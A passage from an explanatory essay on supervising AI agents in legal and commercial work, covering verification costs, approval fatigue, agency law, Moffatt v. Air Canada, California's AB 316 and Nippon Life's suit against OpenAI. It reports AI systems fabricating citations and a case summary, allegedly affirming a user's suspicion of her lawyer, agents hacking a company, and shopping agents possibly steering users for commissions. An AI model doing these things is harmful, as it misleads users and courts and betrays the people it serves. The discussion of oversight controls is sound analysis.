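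It is hard to know which steps are dangerous, and an agent's own confidence is not a reliable guide. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested leading models on Indian law and found that the rate of high-confidence errors reached 31.7%. The models had particular trouble with recent changes to a statute. Benchmarks help somewhat by showing that conflicting authorities and family law deserve extra attention. In *Legal Research Bench*, agents passed only 14.9% of family law questions, against 44.2% in health law.

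Software can also do part of the checking. When Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs, an agent based on GPT-5 found 82.8% of them. It was good at spotting nonexistent cases, but it found only 18.2% of wrong page references. Judging by its overall score, roughly half of its warnings were false alarms, which a person would have to investigate. Newer models may do better, but a lawyer needs to know which kinds of error a checking tool misses before deciding which checks to skip.

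Some random checks are still useful because they can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to look for. But a California lawyer can't rely on sampling for the main authorities in a court filing, because the court in *Del Biaggio* expected the lawyer to read them.

### Whether better agents would need less checking

A paralegal is easier to supervise than an agent because a paralegal works much more slowly. In a contract-drafting study covered in LawNext's *AI tools match or exceed human lawyers in contract drafting benchmark study* (2025), people took nearly 13 minutes per task and AI tools took seconds. A lawyer can read everything a paralegal drafts in a day, but not everything an agent could draft in that time. Among 72 surveyed lawyers who already used AI, 35% said easier verification would do most to increase their use of it, while 21% gave accuracy as the top priority.

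A paralegal who is unsure about a date can also ask the lawyer. *Legal Research Bench* does not measure whether agents ask when they are unsure, and Drozdov and colleagues want future tests to cover how well agents express uncertainty or defer to a person.

Supervisors also learn a paralegal's weaknesses over time, but what they learn about an agent can go out of date as soon as the vendor changes the model. On the Vals AI leaderboard, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.08% and the newer GPT-6 Sol scored 28.85%. A firm that had learned which work it could trust GPT-5.6 Sol to do would have to learn this again for GPT-6 Sol.

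These advantages in supervision would matter less, though, if agents made fewer mistakes. The closest evidence compares AI with lawyers rather than paralegals. In July 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* put 200 research questions to four AI products and to lawyers who worked without generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing their source. The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. Vendors could withdraw their products before publication, which may have made AI look better, but the technology has also improved a great deal since then.

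So agents quite plausibly already do some research more accurately than a typical paralegal. But although the lawyers in that study had a lower average score than the AI products, they had fewer zero scores. A supervisor has more reason to worry about occasional worthless answers than about frequent small omissions, so a better average does not necessarily mean an agent needs less supervision.

Greater accuracy weakens the case for checking everything. If the agent in the earlier example became ten times more accurate, it would make 0.3 errors in 600 steps. A full review would still cost $6,000, but the cost per error caught would rise from about $2,200 to about $22,000. Reviewers may also become less alert as errors become rarer. In the Indian survey of 380 law students, those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often, and a lawyer whose agent is nearly always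 right will have seen few such errors.

But firms will probably give a better agent more work. An agent with a tenth of the error rate that does ten times as much work makes the same number of errors. Greater accuracy also doesn't make each error less harmful, and a client who misses the deadline to sue still loses the whole claim. As agents improve, lawyers can justify lighter checks on routine steps well before they can justify leaving a deadline like that unchecked.

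### The moral crumple zone

Even with a sensible plan for checking, a lawyer may be blamed for errors they had no realistic chance of catching. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this problem. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, despite having had little control, protecting the technology and the company behind it.

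An associate who approves an agent's work late in the evening may have had no say in choosing the agent and have no time to redo its research, but the filing carries the associate's name. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers, the organisations that deploy agents and the people who use them should share the work of oversight. They say that in practice nearly all of it falls on users, and that products come with instructions to "double-check" the results but don't give users the means to do it well.

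They also argue that extended use of automation erodes the skills needed to oversee it. In *Del Biaggio*, the court thought the lawyer's own earlier research should have alerted him to the invented quotations. A lawyer who delegates the research from the start has no earlier research of their own to compare with the agent's answer.

The objection is much weaker for the partners who run the firm. They decide whether to buy the agent, which tasks to give it and how many people will review its work, and they keep the money it saves. Blaming them is more like blaming an employer for the equipment it provided than blaming the machine operator who had to use it. They can also make the associate's job possible by controlling what the agent does, instead of relying on someone to catch its errors afterwards.

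### Limits, approvals and logs

The simplest control is to deny the agent access to tools such as email, so that nobody has to check whether it misused them. National Law Review's *From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (2026), an article from the legal software company Filevine, sorts tasks into green, yellow and red. Agents may do green tasks by themselves, people review the results of yellow ones, and agents may not act alone on red ones such as final settlement negotiations. The article also recommends that agents be unable to email a client, an opponent or a court until a person clicks to release the message.

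Filevine's categories depend largely on whether a task involves legal judgment, so "basic scheduling" is green. That is risky if scheduling includes court deadlines. A safer system would sort tasks by how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo that harm. For example, a lawyer can correct a bad draft later but can't take back a confidential letter that the other side has read.

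Approvals work only if there are few of them. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, relays Kowalkiewicz's description of approval fatigue, in which people just approve after about twenty requests. If a lawyer spent ten seconds approving each of 600 steps, the approvals would take 100 minutes and probably catch very little. If only eight of those steps were irreversible, the lawyer could instead spend ten minutes on each of them and finish in 80 minutes. Neely recommends fewer requests, a short list of actions that the system never approves automatically, and a second check by a different system.

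In *A Supervisory AI Agent Approach to Responsible Use of GenAI*, Ma and Nay demonstrate one form of second check, a supervisory AI that screens each question users ask a legal chatbot. It sends any question outside the chatbot's subject to a lawyer, along with the chatbot's answer. Nay runs a company that sells AI for regulatory work, and the demonstration did not measure how many errors the system caught. A second model may also miss the same errors as the first. But it does not get tired, so it can check the hundreds of routine steps that a person would approve without reading.

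Logs can make some checks very quick. In a sample question from *Legal Research Bench* about a trucking company's lease, Grok 4.3 searched only the web and never the database of court opinions. A lawyer with the log could see that in seconds and send the work back without reading the answer. A lawyer can learn much less from the length of a log. Kimi K2.6 averaged about 112 searches and other tool calls per question and passed 15.5% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 averaged about 29 and had the best score in the study.

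A log can also protect the associate. Suppose an agent sends a client's confidential letter to the other side, and the firm's log shows that the associate received 300 approval requests that day. The associate may still have been careless, but the log is also evidence against the managers who designed the process. Under Rule 5.3(a), disciplinary counsel could ask them how anyone was supposed to review that many requests in a day. If counsel charges only the associate, Elish's objection applies in full.

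## Whether the model works for supervisors who are not lawyers

Rule 5.3 applies to lawyers, so disciplinary counsel can ask a managing partner about an overloaded associate. The rule does not cover a shop owner whose AI agent answers customers, or a consumer who uses one to book a holiday. Neither risks a licence by supervising an agent badly. If the agent harms someone, that person's main remedy is to sue, mostly under general rules that judges and legislators developed with human helpers in mind.

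### What a lawyer has that a shop owner lacks

In a law office, several other arrangements support the lawyer's duty to supervise. Most other users of AI agents have weaker versions of these arrangements or none.

| In a law office | In a small shop | For a consumer |
|---|---|---|
| A licence the state can take away | Usually none for selling ordinary goods | None |
| A duty to the client that the lawyer keeps after delegating the work | Duties under the contract of sale, which the shop's terms can narrow | Rarely any duty beyond ordinary care |
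| A signature that vouches for each court filing | No equivalent for emails or price lists | None, unless the consumer goes to court without a lawyer |
| A regulator that takes individual complaints | Consumer protection agencies, which seldom pursue a single complaint | None |
| Often, malpractice insurance | General liability insurance, which mostly covers injury and property damage | Seldom any relevant cover |

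The duty to the client matters most after something goes wrong, because a lawyer can't easily contract out of it. The Model Rules forbid lawyers to limit their malpractice liability in advance unless another lawyer represents the client in making that agreement. AI vendors routinely cap what they owe law firms, but the firms can't cap what they owe a client who has no other lawyer. A shop can put such a limit in its terms of sale, which few customers will read.

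Because lawyers are licensed, a lawyer who never looks at an agent's work may break Rule 5.3 before anyone suffers a loss, while a shop owner who does the same usually breaks no rule until a customer is harmed.

It is reasonable not to license most shopkeepers. A customer who receives the wrong kettle wants a refund, and licensing shops to protect people from bad chatbots would cost far more than it saved. Doctors and accountants already have licences, regulators and insurers, so the supervision model should work fairly well for them. It works worst for people who need no licence but whose agents can do serious harm, such as an online seller whose agent tells parents which car seat will fit their baby.

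### What general agency law offers instead

Agency law covers anyone who acts through somebody else, so it is the obvious substitute for the paralegal rules. Whether a contract binds the principal depends mainly on the agent's authority. An agent has actual authority to do what the principal has asked, expressly or by implication. It has apparent authority if the principal's own words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may act.

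Suppose a furniture shop tells a sales assistant never to give more than 10% off, and the assistant promises a customer 40% off. The assistant had no actual authority to offer that discount, but the shop is probably bound by it, because the customer didn't know about the instruction and had good reason to think a sales assistant could agree on a price. If the assistant had offered a $2,000 sofa for $1, the customer would find it much harder to show that this belief was reasonable.

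Under agency law, the shop's customers can bring tort claims on the same two grounds as a law firm's clients, vicarious liability and direct liability. An owner who let an untested agent answer safety questions could be directly liable, much as they could be for hiring an assistant who couldn't read the labels.

In *AI Agents and the Law*, Mark Riedl and Deven Desai argue that the law binds principals to their agents' deals because outsiders would stop dealing with agents if principals could keep the gains and refuse the losses. Outsiders also have some protection when an agent lacks authority, because the law assumes the agent guarantees that the authority is real. A human agent who breaks that guarantee may have to compensate the outsider personally, which software can't do.

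According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), principals trying to escape liability usually argue that there was no agency relationship or that the agent exceeded its authority. Both arguments could become easier when the agent is a program. Under the Restatement, a program is not an agent, so there is no agency relationship. And an AI agent that does something bizarre has almost certainly gone beyond what its user wanted. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman's warning that agency stops being useful "at precisely the point where AI speed, autonomy, and opacity become most problematic".

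An injured customer may therefore do better to rely on DeMott's view that a program is simply its user's equipment.

### Where agency law guides and where it breaks down

Kolt uses agency law mainly to identify problems and doesn't claim that its rules already apply to software. Agency law is most helpful when instructions are vague. In Kolt's example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, without saying which products it may sell or how it may advertise them. Under the Restatement, a human agent would have to interpret the principal's wishes reasonably, and sometimes ask. Kolt suggests that developers could train AI agents to be uncertain about their users' goals, which should make them ask more often.

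The rules on subagents are also useful. A human agent may normally appoint a helper only if the principal consents, or in an emergency when the principal can't be reached. AutoGPT, an early AI agent, could already create other agents to help it. A consumer whose holiday-booking agent does this may not know how many programs are using their credit card.

The duty of loyalty is harder to transfer. Human agents must put the principal's interests first and may not profit secretly from the work. Kolt accepts that evidence of AI agents pursuing their own interests is limited, but points out that profit-making companies build the most advanced agents and that users may not notice a conflict of interest. For example, a shopping agent might favour stores that pay its developer a commission. A lawyer who secretly took commissions for steering clients could lose their licence, whereas the shopper would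 have to discover the arrangement and then find a law against it.

Developers could in theory make an AI agent respond to rewards and penalties by giving it a financial interest. But Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent.

Consumers also cannot easily replace rewards with monitoring. Kolt notes that users may find it hard to tell whether an agent did a job well, even after it has finished. This is a bigger problem for consumers than for lawyers, who can recognise a weak argument in their own field. A consumer who asks an agent to compare mortgages probably does so because they find it hard to do themselves.

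### Technical limits and proof of authority

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, draw a different conclusion from the same problems. They treat agency law as a list of harms and look to software engineering for ways to avoid them. One is the application programming interface (API), a fixed set of requests that one program will accept from another. If a shop's payment system rejects any price below cost, the agent can't sell below cost, whatever it has been told and however persuasive the customer is. They consider such controls arguably stronger than the law's methods of disciplining a human agent. They also want developers to train agents to be loyal and to avoid conflicts of interest, and want agents to explain themselves in time for users to correct a mistake.

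Their approach suits small businesses better than Rule 5.3 would, because a vendor can build the limits once for thousands of shops whose owners know nothing about supervising software. But an API limits transactions much more effectively than it limits statements. For example, an agent that can't sell a sofa for $1 can still promise that price in an email. Kolt also describes agents that type and click in an ordinary web browser, and these may face only the limits that a website sets for human customers.

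Desai and Riedl mention an entrepreneur whose AI tools ran much of his company and sometimes quoted wrong prices. He honoured the prices and kept testing the software. A business with healthy profits can afford to do that, and doing so avoids a lawsuit. But if a shop sold its whole stock at half price overnight, honouring those prices might put it out of business.

Outsiders also need to know whether an agent represents anyone. South and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose extending the protocols that let people log in to one website with an account from another. An agent would carry three digital credentials, which identify the user, identify the agent, and record what the user has authorised it to do. Other computers could verify these credentials, so a hotel could confirm that a real customer had allowed the agent to spend up to $500 before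 accepting its booking.

Such a record would settle many arguments about actual authority, but it would not always help the outsider. A hotel that can see the $500 limit but accepts a $900 booking could hardly claim that the agent appeared to have authority for it. The credentials also would not show that the agent had done its job well, since an agent can stay within its limit and still book the wrong week.

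### Electronic agents in contract law

Contract law has dealt with automated transactions for decades. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a version of which every state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that acts without a person's review. Two such agents can form a contract between their users even if no individual knew about the terms. The drafters' comments compare the program to a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. That comparison avoids the question of whether software can be an agent in the older legal sense.

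The act works well for a shop's customers, who can hold the shop to an automated sale without proving that anyone there approved it. It protects consumers less when they use their own agents. It lets individuals undo some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's electronic agent, such as ordering 100 items instead of 10 on a website that offers no chance to correct the order. On its ordinary meaning, that protection does not cover a mistake by the consumer's own agent. Desai and Riedl cite a journalist whose AI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs. The seller had done nothing wrong, so the journalist would have needed a generous refund policy or a claim against the agent's developer to get the money back.

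Ordinary contract law still protects the user in extreme cases. A seller who knows that an order must be a mistake usually can't enforce it. But the act deals with transactions, so someone an agent defames or injures must rely on tort law.

### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of Canada's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt was using Air Canada's website to plan a trip after a grandmother's death. According to the site's chatbot, travellers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket. According to another page, the airline didn't grant the fare after travel. Moffatt bought tickets and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the claim.

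Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The airline's argument would have been just as weak if a human employee had given the advice, since companies are often liable for what their staff tell customers.

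American courts do not have to follow a decision by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, and this one is narrower than its fame suggests. Moffatt won because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked, and its own website contradicted the answer, so the tribunal easily found the airline careless. A company with good records of its testing would have a better defence. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so the tribunal didn't decide whether well-drafted terms could have defeated the claim.

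### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has since put part of the tribunal's reasoning into a statute. Assembly Bill 316 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm. Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, such a defendant may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule applies equally to law firms, shops, consumers and vendors. In her office's statement *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), Assemblywoman Maggy Krell defended the bill by citing cases in which AI had encouraged children to harm themselves.

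The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". The ban removes a defence without creating a new right to sue, so an injured person must still prove every part of an existing claim, including a lack of ordinary care if the claim is for negligence. The careful lawyer whose agent entered 1 May instead of 1 March could still win in California by proving that the checks were reasonable, without arguing that the agent acted autonomously.

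Defendants may also still present evidence on causation and foreseeability. The state Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available, according to a floor analysis by the California Legislature (2025). A shop owner whose agent emailed a customer's address to a stranger may not argue that the agent acted on its own, but may argue that nobody could have foreseen it. Much of the evidence for the two arguments will be the same, so courts will find it awkward to separate them. The ban will probably make the most difference when a company has little defence except that the agent acted on its own.

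### One message from a law firm and one from a shop

Suppose a caterer is hurt in a crash that also damages her van. Her law firm's AI agent emails her that she can sign an insurer's form about the van without affecting her injury claim. But the form gives up both claims, and she loses $20,000. A furniture shop's AI agent also promises her that 200 chairs will arrive before Saturday's wedding. She orders them because of that promise, they arrive on Monday, and she has to refund the couple $20,000. Nobody at either business read its agent's message.

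The client can sue the law firm for malpractice. Sending her legal advice that no lawyer has read is probably careless in itself, so she doesn't need to rely on vicarious liability or a theory about what an AI agent is. The firm's engagement letter can't cap her claim unless another lawyer represented her when she signed it. The firm's insurer may pay if the policy doesn't exclude the agent's work. She can also complain to the state bar, and disciplinary counsel could ask why the agent was able to send legal advice by itself.

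Her claim against the shop is stronger in that she may not have to prove that anyone was negligent. A seller that promises a delivery date and misses it has usually broken the contract, even if it took care, and the agent's promise is likely to count as the shop's own.

But the shop's terms may say that delivery dates are only estimates and that it won't pay for consequential losses, such as the refund to the couple. She might then recover nothing beyond the price of the chairs. If the terms don't protect the shop, it will probably have to pay from its own funds, because a general liability policy is unlikely to cover a purely financial loss from a late delivery. A regulator is unlikely to investigate one late order. Either business could try to recover its losses from its AI vendor, but the vendor's contract would probably cap the amount.

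Strangers get much less from the lawyer's extra duties. Suppose either agent had instead emailed a rival caterer's biggest customer with a false story about food poisoning. The rival is not the law firm's client and never accepted the shop's terms. In both cases the rival would have to sue for defamation and usually prove that a person was at least careless. The rival would still be somewhat better off if the law firm were responsible, because the firm is more likely to have relevant insurance and the rival could also complain to the bar.

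### Legal help without a lawyer

When an AI system gives legal help directly to the public, there may be no lawyer to hold responsible. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites two studies that found writing flagged as AI-generated in more than 18% of court filings by people representing themselves.

Nippon Life Insurance Company of America, whose opponent had used ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago on 4 March 2026. The lawsuit was one of the first to test an AI company's responsibility for such filings. According to the complaint (Nippon Life, 2026), Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against the insurer in January 2024 and agreed not to sue over it again. A year later, her lawyer told her that she could not reopen the case. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her.

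Nippon alleges that ChatGPT agreed that he was, that she dismissed her lawyers as a result, and that the chatbot then drafted a motion to reopen the case. The judge denied the motion in February 2025. By the time Nippon sued, she had allegedly filed 44 motions and similar papers in a second lawsuit, all with ChatGPT's help. One filing cited a case that does not exist, and ChatGPT produced a summary of that case when Nippon's side asked about it.

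Nippon accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, abusing the legal process and practising law without a licence. Canadian Lawyer's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sues OpenAI for practising law* reports that the company wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages.

In May, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit. In the filing, quoted in The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026), the company argued that ChatGPT is "not a person" and that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and use it as a tool. It was up to her and the judge in her own cases to decide whether her arguments were appropriate. The lawsuit against OpenAI was still pending on 9 October 2026.

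The claim about unlicensed practice has some force. Kalish thinks the case would be straightforward if an unlicensed friend had given Dela Torre the same help. The Illinois statute Nippon relies on refers to a "person", but Nippon can reply that it is suing OpenAI, a legal person, rather than ChatGPT. Kalish points out that a 1917 Illinois statute banning corporations from providing legal services fits the facts better, but Nippon did not rely on it. If Nippon loses on this claim, we may therefore learn little about whether AI companies are allowed to give legal advice in Illinois.

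Nippon's claim of interference is harder to prove because it depends on knowledge and intention. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT can have neither in the way the law requires. Nippon replies that OpenAI showed its own intention through the way it trained the model. Nippon also cites Gervais and Nay, who describe how AI agents display behaviour that the law associates with intent. It adds that OpenAI described agents that hacked another company as "hyperfocused" on their goal. Nippon's claim would be easier to prove if courts adopted Ayres and Balkin's proposal to ascribe intentions to programs.

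Nippon is also an unusual party to enforce a licensing law. Kalish traces such laws to a concern about unlicensed people representing others in court. In an 1841 case, the Illinois Supreme Court described its licensing statute as protection "against the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". Nippon says Dela Torre gave up competent lawyers because of a chatbot's bad advice, but she would get nothing if Nippon won. If she sued OpenAI herself, she would have no ordinary malpractice claim, because ChatGPT was never her lawyer. OpenAI would also point out that its users agree not to treat the chatbot as a substitute for professional advice.

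The supervision model can't fill this gap without making the service much less useful. OpenAI describes ChatGPT as an aid to "access to justice", and many people who ask it legal questions can't afford a lawyer. If a lawyer had to review every answer, most of those people would get no answer. But Dela Torre's case is a weak example of that need, because she had a lawyer who, according to the insurer, had already given her the right answer.

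Developers could instead limit what a chatbot does. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* (2026) argues that a system's design, rather than a disclaimer, should separate legal information from legal practice. Such a system might explain what a settlement is but refuse to draft a motion to overturn one. This would prevent some harm, but it would also deny help to people with good claims. According to Nippon's complaint, OpenAI changed its terms in October 2025 to prohibit using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice. Such a term puts the responsibility on the user, who may never have read it.

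*OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* reports that when Nippon sued, New York legislators were considering a bill to stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and to let affected users sue the companies behind them. Such a law would give a misled user a defendant able to pay damages. It might not help someone in Dela Torre's position, though, because a chatbot can give disastrous legal advice without pretending to be a lawyer.
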